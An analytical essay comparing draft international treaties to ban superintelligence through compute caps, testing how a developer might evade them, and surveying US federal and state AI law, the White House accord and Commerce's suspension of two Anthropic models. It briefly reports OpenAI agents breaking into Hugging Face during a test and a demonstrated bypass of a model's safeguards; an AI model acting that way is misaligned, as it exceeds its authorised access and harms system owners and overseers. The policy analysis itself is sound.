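Governments have not agreed to limit AI capabilities, but researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would do so. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, because they fear it could escape human control and kill everyone. Three of the drafts, one from 2023 and two from 2025, are detailed enough to test against a company's plans. Each would require governments to stop private developers from training AI models with more than a set amount of computation, but the limits work differently and leave different gaps.

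### The duty to stop private development

The earliest of the three drafts, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), covers private developers as well as states. Under Article II, each party must prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a limit called the Moratorium Threshold. Each party must also regulate anyone who develops or uses a system above a lower limit, the Danger Threshold, and require them to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits. Miotti's summary of the treaty looks like a state-only prohibition, in which the parties "agree not to develop" systems above the Moratorium Threshold.

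A company therefore could not rely on the summary's wording. But the draft leaves enforcement to "appropriate measures" and, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, does not expressly require criminal penalties. It also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, although developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. On a literal reading, a very large modern training run might contain too few 32-bit operations to reach the limit.

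*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a longer text. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence. A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

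Both 2025 texts require a party to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. Article IV adds that a party may not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to train above the limit. This covers a company acting for its own purposes, whether or not its conduct counts as the state's. Both texts count training operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or as the total in whatever format the developer uses, whichever is higher, so a company gains nothing by changing format.

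The annotated draft states most duties with "shall", the usual treaty word for an obligation. Scher and colleagues often use the present tense instead ("prohibits and prevents"). A reluctant party might argue that this wording states a policy rather than an obligation, but the clauses on inspection and withdrawal would make little sense if the text were not binding.

In the table, post-training means further training after a model's initial phase. The 2025 texts also use the term for any training of a model that predates the treaty.

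| | 2023 draft | 2025 agreement | Annotated draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit (FLOP) | 10^24 to develop a system | 10^24 for a training run, 10^23 for post-training | Same as the 2025 agreement |
| Lower limit (FLOP) | 10^21 | 10^22 | 10^22 |
| Approval between the limits | Home state, under its own rules | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing | International agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval |
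| Governing council | None until the parties negotiate an agency | United States and China, by consensus | 15 states, mostly by majority |
| Non-party states | No provision | Chip embargo, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Same as the 2025 agreement |
| Notice of withdrawal | 6 months | 12 months, with surrender of large chip clusters | Same as the 2025 agreement |

The upper limit is low. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had used more than 10^25 operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The 2023 draft bans possession and use as well as development, so companies would have to withdraw those models. The 2025 texts let them stay in service but limit further training. Scher and colleagues defend the choice by pointing to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap ships they had already built.

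MIRI has kept the basic duty since. Its May 2026 summary repeats the thresholds and describes Article I as forbidding a party from letting others within its jurisdiction work towards superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) republished the agreement in conference proceedings in July. In June, Miotti (2026) renewed his own call in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also assumes a cap on training computation, but focuses on when states should relax it.

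### Chips, approvals and forbidden research

The 2025 texts control hardware first, because AI chips are expensive and few companies make them. The texts measure computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that the government has declared to an international body. Each party has 120 days to find and register all such clusters on its territory, and must then update the register every 90 days.

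A company could keep its chips, and a large data centre could stay where it is, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. Inspectors would monitor what the chips do, using cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of the work the company had declared. If they could not tell whether the chips were doing forbidden training, the company would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues point out that permanent supervision of a private business is not new, since American regulators already keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

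The 16-chip figure is consistent with the training limits. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their maximum speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. A hobbyist or small laboratory could therefore train modest models without supervision, but could not realistically reach the upper limit.

A developer that wants to train between the two limits must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation needed through its government. Under the 2025 agreement, American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the site and approve the run in writing, even if the developer is French. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and the international body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities.

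Article VIII of both texts restricts research, since better algorithms would otherwise make the computing limits useless. The international body sorts restricted research into a controlled category, which governments monitor, and a banned one, which they must prohibit and prevent. Each party must assign a national agency to deter violations and must pass any laws the agency needs to impose penalties. Article IV has no similar penalty clause for oversized training, although a party could hardly ban such training effectively without penalties.

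The wording is weakest on the sale of chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of an essential type of manufacturing machine. Article VI of the 2025 agreement provides that "No Party sells or transfers AI chips" without authorisation. As with the nuclear treaty's rule on supplying equipment, it is unclear whether this covers private sellers. A tribunal would probably apply Article VI to private sales, because other paragraphs restrict sales without specifying the seller. Requiring each party to forbid unauthorised sales by anyone within its jurisdiction would remove the doubt.

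The ban on assisting forbidden research has a similar problem. It also addresses the treaty's parties, but the accompanying notes apply it to a company that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. The separate duty to prohibit and prevent forbidden research "by any entity" is a better legal basis for covering such a company.

### States that do not join

Under Article I of both 2025 texts, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could, if unsupervised, lead to superintelligence. The rule would not bind non-parties, so the parties would have to enforce it by refusing to supply them with chips. Article VI sets a presumption against selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-party states and to companies there. Sales of even ordinary advanced chips would need authorisation. A company in a non-party state could still rent chips in a party state over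 the internet, but inspectors would monitor those chips like any others. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals as a possible further step.

Taiwan is a special case because it has TSMC's factories but most governments do not recognise it as a state. The drafters suggest following the nuclear example. Taiwan is outside the non-proliferation treaty but accepts international inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

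Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" against a state or "other actor" if there is credible evidence of work towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The target could be a company, or a state that has not joined the treaty. The party should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but the article also allows cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. The acting state must limit harm to civilians, explain its actions publicly, and stop once the danger has ended. The governing council reviews each action afterwards.

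The legal basis for these strikes is doubtful. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Some governments claim a right to act before an imminent attack, but a company training a model in a data centre is not obviously preparing one. Parties could promise not to retaliate against each other, but they could not remove a non-party state's protection under the Charter, which prevails over other treaties. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would act against a mortal danger regardless of the treaty, and that stating this openly deters violations and makes abuse easier to limit. Their prediction about governments is reasonable, but it does not make a strike lawful.

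### A company with 5 × 10^24 operations to run

Suppose the developer in the test case plans a run of 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues give about the same figure for gpt-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. On their assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s could finish the run in about six days.

If the company starts the run in its home state and that state is a party, all three drafts require the government to stop it. Under Article IV of the 2025 texts, a government that discovers such a run must also report it, and the run may resume only with international approval.

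The company might instead split the work by training a model with 9 × 10^23 operations, saving it, and continuing from the saved copy in new runs. The 2025 texts set their limits for each run and have no express rule for adding runs together. If the later runs counted as post-training, each could use at most 10^23 operations, and the company would need 41 of them to reach its original total. If they counted as initial training, it would need five.

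The approval rule would probably stop this, because each run exceeds 10^22. Inspectors could see that each run started from the model the previous one produced, and either the American or the Chinese side could refuse approval. The annotated draft gives less protection, because a busy agency might approve a run by default if it neither replied nor asked for more time. Opponents could also argue that the whole series is one run, because a run means "any computational process" that adjusts a model's parameters. The company would answer that each process ended when the model was saved.

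To avoid asking for approval, the company would need about 500 runs of just under 10^22 operations. These would take ten years if run one after another on an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips. Running them simultaneously on 500 such clusters would be much faster, but Article V forbids networking small stockpiles to get around the rules or using them for prohibited training. The company could also start with an open model already trained with 5 × 10^24 operations and improve it in steps of 10^23, but each step would need approval.

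The 2023 draft deals more simply with development split into several runs, because its limit depends on the computation required to develop a system. The finished system needed 5 × 10^24 operations, however many runs the company divided them into. A future draft could combine this approach with the 2025 rules on approval, and count the computation used for any earlier model the company started from.

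Next, suppose the company moves the work to a subsidiary in a non-party state. The home government could argue that the subsidiary is outside its jurisdiction and that Article IV no longer applies. 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price and could complete the run in about two months. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 of these chips is probably easy to find, but they are unsure about one with 1,000.

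Article VI should stop party states from supplying new chips to the subsidiary, but it cannot remove chips already there. The treaty can restrict the parent company's help more easily. Article I forbids a party to permit activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, which probably covers the parent sending money, code and engineers for a forbidden training run. If the parent develops new training methods for the subsidiary, Article VIII may also apply. A subsidiary that used old methods, local staff and chips bought before the treaty might fall outside all these rules, leaving the parties with only sanctions or force.

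The 2023 draft has no provision on non-party states, but its ban on transfer, possession and use would prevent a parent company from bringing home a model built in one. The 2025 texts forbid a party to deploy superintelligence but do not as clearly forbid companies to use an imported model that exceeds the training limit.

Finally, the company could stay where it is and wait for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, after about 18 months the company could match its planned model without exceeding the upper limit. In less than six years, it could do so with under 10^22 operations, which would not require approval. A single invention could shorten the wait. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation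 about sevenfold.

The 2025 agreement allows its technical body to lower the thresholds, though the United States or China can veto a change. In an emergency, the head of that body can lower them immediately for 30 days. The agreement also restricts new training methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation required. A company could plausibly claim that saving a fifth of the computation is not dramatic, but eight such improvements in succession would reduce it almost sixfold. The annotated draft avoids this argument by restricting any improvement in capability or efficiency, but that would also cover much routine engineering. The 2023 draft does not restrict research, and relies on the parties to review its main threshold at least once a year.

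Companies can also get more from a finished model, for example by giving it better instructions or more time to work. Neither 2025 text counts this as training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that if a model could do substantial AI research by itself, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more intrusive inspections. Their assessment of existing models is now more than a year old, so negotiators should check it before adopting the rest of the design.

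### Can a ban define superintelligence in advance?

Both 2025 texts define superintelligence as an AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, and there might be no proof of it until the disaster happened. If a government had to prove that a company was building superintelligence, the ban would be almost impossible to enforce in time.

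Article II requires the parties to assume that any developer that exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, whatever it says about its intentions. An inspector then only has to measure computation. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they maintain that nobody can reliably predict them before training.

The presumption will sometimes be wrong. A large model for medical research might exceed the limit and threaten nobody, so the technical body can approve exceptions. The opposite mistake is more serious. A company might discover a dangerous method that works well below the limit. The wider ban on activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence could cover this, but it is too vague to be a good basis for punishing a researcher who did not know where the boundary was. National laws could use the numerical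 limits to define crimes and the wider language to let officials pause a project.

The 2023 draft also bans human-level AI, which it defines as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks. This threshold is less extreme than the ability to destroy humanity, but harder to apply. People already disagree about whether existing models have reached human level, and a company could find experts to support whichever answer suited it.

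Companies would adapt to any measurable rule, including one for ending the ban. Finke expects them to work hard to satisfy the conditions for relaxing a limit, whether or not doing so achieves the limit's purpose. If the conditions were safety tests, for example, developers would have a strong incentive to train models to pass them. He recommends a fixed initial period in which a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. This would give the experts time to learn, but he acknowledges that companies expecting the limit to expire could spend the period preparing to expand. The 2025 texts have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest relaxing the restrictions under conditions that include several years of success by safety researchers.

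### Who would check the companies

A national agency would do much of the daily work, and neither 2025 text requires it to be independent. If the home government owns shares in the developer, or its army relies on the developer's models, officials might accept too readily that a new technique falls outside the research ban, or punish a violation lightly. The 2023 draft is more exposed to this problem, because each government reports its own large computing sites and the parties only promise to negotiate about outside evaluators.

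The 2025 agreement compensates by involving rival governments, since a Chinese inspector has little reason to favour an American company. The agreement also protects employees who report violations, cancels contract terms that would silence them, and requires parties to offer them asylum. For a company's engineers, these protections may matter more than the national agency's formal status.

The weak point of Scher and colleagues' draft is the challenge inspection. The governing council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States could block an inspection of an American company, and China could block an inspection of a Chinese company. The annotated draft requires only a majority of its 15 members. Scher and colleagues rely on the two powers' intelligence agencies as another check. An agency may discover a hidden data centre, but the council would still have to agree before inspectors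 could demand entry.

Under the 2025 agreement, the technical body passes information about declared runs to the American and Chinese governments. A European developer might reasonably worry that its methods would reach competitors in those countries, even though inspectors are not allowed to remove data from the site. Companies would probably prefer the annotated draft, under which the agency keeps the information to itself unless it finds a violation.

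Scher and colleagues also concede that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that succeeded in controlling superintelligence could give enormous power to perhaps ten people or fewer. They recommend shared international control and narrow legal powers. The annotated draft allows monitoring of researchers' whereabouts, while the later MIRI text mentions only their employment.

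### Rivals outside the agreement

Companies in party states would fear losing their lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think that if both countries stopped without enforcing the limit elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The 2023 draft would enter into force 60 days after its second ratification, when companies in almost every country would still be free to continue.

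Governments would want to be able to leave the treaty if this happened. Finke suggests that a non-party's realistic chance of overtaking the parties might be one of the rare changes of circumstances that justify withdrawal under general international law. He recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long. The 2025 texts require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or destroy its large chip clusters. These terms would reassure the remaining states, but a government that believed its companies were about to fall behind might prefer to break the agreement and keep the chips.

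Some critics doubt that states would accept such control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares plans for an international AI agency with the failed proposals after 1945 for international control of atomic energy, and finds some of the same obstacles. It suggests governments might find it easier to steer development towards technologies that favour defenders. Scher and colleagues reply that some weapons, perhaps including engineered diseases, may always be cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defence can eventually win, attackers may have better tools first.

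Others question whether the danger justifies this particular remedy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that Yudkowsky and Soares argue much less fully for two of the claims they need, that a treaty is the best response and that states must adopt it now. MIRI's researchers have since tried to fill that gap, arguing that delay would let more chips spread around the world and might produce models whose everyday use was already dangerous. Their argument supports acting early but does not prove that lighter controls would fail.

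The MIRI researchers admit that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement, and propose reaching it in stages. The United States and China would first track chips and share limited information, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. Companies would have to do little beyond reporting in the early stages, which makes those stages more realistic. But developers would also see the limits coming. Since the 2025 texts allow models trained before the agreement to stay in use, a company that expected the final limit to take effect would have good reason to train its largest models first. A temporary cap during the negotiations would reduce that incentive, but the two governments would have to agree on it before they had finished building the system to verify it.

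## United States law and the frontier developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American companies, so a treaty limiting frontier training would depend heavily on American law. The United States can make international commitments in more than one way, but they usually don't bind companies until Congress passes a statute.

### From a signature to a rule for companies

Under Article II of the Constitution, the President makes treaties with the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in the Congress that opens in January 2027, so they would need at least 11 Republican votes to reach 67. Senators cannot start the process themselves, because the President negotiates treaties and decides whether to ratify them. President Trump opposes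 international regulation of AI.

A President can also conclude an executive agreement, which binds the United States internationally as a treaty does. Both houses of Congress approve some of these agreements by simple majority, as they did the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, and Congress can write rules for companies into the same act. Others rest only on powers the President already has. The President can use those powers to open an incident channel with Beijing, but not to outlaw something that American companies may lawfully do.

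Courts might not enforce a treaty even if the Senate has consented to it, as *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows. A treaty required the Texas authorities to tell José Medellín, a Mexican on death row for the murder of two girls in Houston, that he could contact his consulate, but they had not done so. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States must review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, and Medellín relied on the international court's judgment in his case against Texas.

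The Supreme Court ruled against Medellín by six votes to three, though it accepted that the United States had an international obligation. In the UN Charter, each member only "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions, and the majority read this as a promise that the political branches would act, not as an instruction to judges. Lawyers call such a provision non-self-executing. The President could not turn the provision into domestic law alone. Texas executed Medellín that August, and the International Court later held that the United States had breached its order to prevent the execution.

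An AI treaty that required each party to "prohibit and prevent" oversized training runs would probably be non-self-executing too, because the wording calls for further government action. Drafters could try to give some provisions direct effect, but only Congress can create a federal crime, so a ban with prison terms would need a statute anyway. Congress could also undo the ban later. If a new statute contradicts an older treaty, American courts apply the statute, even though this leaves the United States in breach of the treaty.

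The wording of the statute also matters, as the Supreme Court showed in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, learned that her husband had made her friend pregnant. Over several months she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, causing a minor burn on the friend's thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention and closely follows its definition of a chemical weapon.

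A literal reading of the definition covered what Bond did, since she used toxic chemicals for no peaceful purpose. But all nine justices agreed that her conviction could not stand. Six held that Congress had not clearly shown that it intended to reach a local assault of the kind that states normally prosecute. The other three thought the words plainly covered her but that Congress had no power to go so far. The justices were troubled by the same breadth that lets the convention cover a new poison.

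A training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is very different from the local assault in *Bond*, and Congress could probably regulate it under its power over interstate commerce, without a treaty. But *Bond* shows the risk of copying a treaty's definition into a criminal statute and leaving the courts to work out its limits. If the statute banned "developing superintelligence", a company could argue that its model isn't superintelligence in the ordinary sense of the word. Making it an offence to train above a compute threshold would leave much less room for argument.

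### No federal licence to train

As of early December 2026, a company needs no federal licence to train an AI model of any size in the United States. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models (quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*).

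Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final text has a clause ruling out such a system, which Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) attributes to the administration's concern for American competitiveness.

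President Biden had gone a little further in 2023 with an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government. Developers did not need permission for these runs, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What the states demand

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and imposes its strictest requirements on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model they deploy. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the act covers some unreleased models. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days,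 or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If a company's framework promises not to train beyond a certain point without better safeguards, the company could face a penalty for breaking that promise. But the company writes the promise itself and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

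New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It imposes much the same duties to publish, but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. Developers had to start registering in November 2026. Registration identifies developers to the state but does not approve their models. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which in any case did not cover training.

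Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits, so that a developer is not the only judge of whether it follows its safety framework. Under California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, outside review would be voluntary. Private bodies approved by the state would certify developers that applied, and certification would give them a defence if someone sued over an injury.

None of the four measures lets an official forbid a training run because the resulting model would be too capable. An audit may produce an embarrassing report, and a late incident report may lead to a fine, but neither can block a training run. California came closest to controlling training in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely.

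The state thresholds are also much too high to carry out the draft treaties on superintelligence. SB 53 covers developers whose training runs exceed 10^26 operations, 100 times the upper limit in the 2025 drafts. California's method of counting is better suited to this purpose because it adds later fine-tuning to the original run, so a company could not avoid the threshold by training one model in stages.

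California may go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories. A shutdown power could stop a dangerous training run already under way, if legislators applied it to models in training as well as those in use.

### The attempt to override state laws

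The technology industry and the Trump administration have spent more than a year trying to replace or block state AI laws. Congress can do this through pre-emption, in which a federal statute displaces state law on the same subject. On 1 July 2025, however, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

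Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation impliedly pre-empts some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the President nor the commission can cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group is probably right about the executive order, because a President cannot displace state law just by disagreeing with it.

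Political pressure has sometimes worked anyway. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a bill on frontier developers was "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes. The bill, from the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required safety plans and incident reports. It had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

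Debate in Congress has shifted to whether federal law should override state AI laws. In June, a draft from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a three-year pre-emption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan outlined a rewrite that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The full text has not been published, and someone will have to decide when a state law counts as stronger, for example whether a shorter deadline for reporting incidents is stronger than an outside audit.

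Federal law would matter more to a treaty than the state laws it displaced. If Congress implemented a treaty with a uniform ban on large training runs, no state could license one. But if Congress pre-empted state safety rules before any treaty existed, and set no limit on capability, companies could face fewer restraints than they do now.

### Bills that would let Washington say no

Five proposals in the outgoing Congress would give the federal government some power over dangerous models. They differ in when that power begins.

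*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before each release of an advanced model, but a licence to release does not limit training or internal deployment.

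The FRONTIER rewrite addresses some of that problem. Lau and colleagues report that it would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. An auditor might therefore see a dangerous project before release. As introduced, the bill covered developers training models with more than 10^26 operations and varied their duties with their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

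The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down systems after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A covered system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during a structured test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside such tests.

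Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would clearly stop training. It would permanently ban superintelligence and freeze work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place. During the freeze, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). A training run of 5 × 10^24 operations would be under the threshold, although the department's head would adjust the threshold every year.

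The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment after the freeze. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that companies building them would need a federal charter. Companies could lose their charter for a violation and have to surrender their technology for destruction, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* adds that the bill would direct American policy towards international agreements and export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. The bill is the only one of the five that looks much like the implementing legislation a capability treaty would need.

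Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that does not pass by early January, when the old Congress ends. The Democratic majorities will make hearings easier, but a Senate minority can usually block a bill that lacks 60 votes. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes, but that it would be hard to overcome a veto without weakening the rules so much that they are not very useful. He sees better prospects for incident reports, whistleblower protections and possibly kill switches.

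### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and unintended access to other people's computer systems.
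2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer applies during training, unlike several of the bills in Congress. But monitoring a capability does not limit it. A company could watch its model learn to break into computer networks, have an auditor confirm that the monitoring worked, and continue training.

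The accord is neither a statute nor an executive order, and it contains no penalties. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the controls. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies writes that an agreement meant to bind anyone should contain neither word. The accord uses the firmer "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and establish standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message to the companies as an instruction to police themselves.

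The accord also does not set up a government auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The deadline makes it easier to notice when a company has no auditor, but the accord has no penalty for companies that ignore the deadline.

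A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long used it against companies that broke their public privacy promises. The FTC must show that a statement or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The words "believe" and "should" would help a company's defence, but the signatories also state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The FTC would have a good case against a company that told customers an independent auditor had checked its controls when nobody had, but a poor one against a company that hired a lenient auditor and described the work accurately.

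Even a successful case would do little to restrict training. A first case usually ends with an order to stop the deception, which a developer could obey by withdrawing its promise. A company that later violates the order can be fined. Facebook, for example, settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order. The commission would also have to choose to bring the case, and its recent proposal on pre-emption does not suggest that it wants stricter AI rules.

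### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order disclaiming any mandatory licence, his Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two existing models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

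The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use its cyber abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company complied with the directive but objected to recalling a product on that evidence.

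Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. It has sent many such letters about chips for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world. Before the letter's contents were known, Just Security guessed that Commerce was relying on its powers over weapons of mass destruction.

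According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the directive instead relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls over emerging technologies, and on a regulation covering exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm considers both uses novel. Commerce had previously thought it could control a model's weights but not the model itself. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

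The controls did not last long enough to settle these questions. On 26 June Commerce let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the letter in which Anthropic agreed to address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. OpenAI meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalizing the administration's existing practice.

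The June letter restricted access but did not require Anthropic to stop training. If American staff train a model on chips in Texas and the company keeps the weights there, it is hard to see what it has exported. Commerce could slow the work by keeping foreign employees away from the model, which would hurt a laboratory that had hired many of its researchers abroad. But that would be an odd and easily challenged way to enforce a compute threshold, since a company with enough American engineers could continue training.

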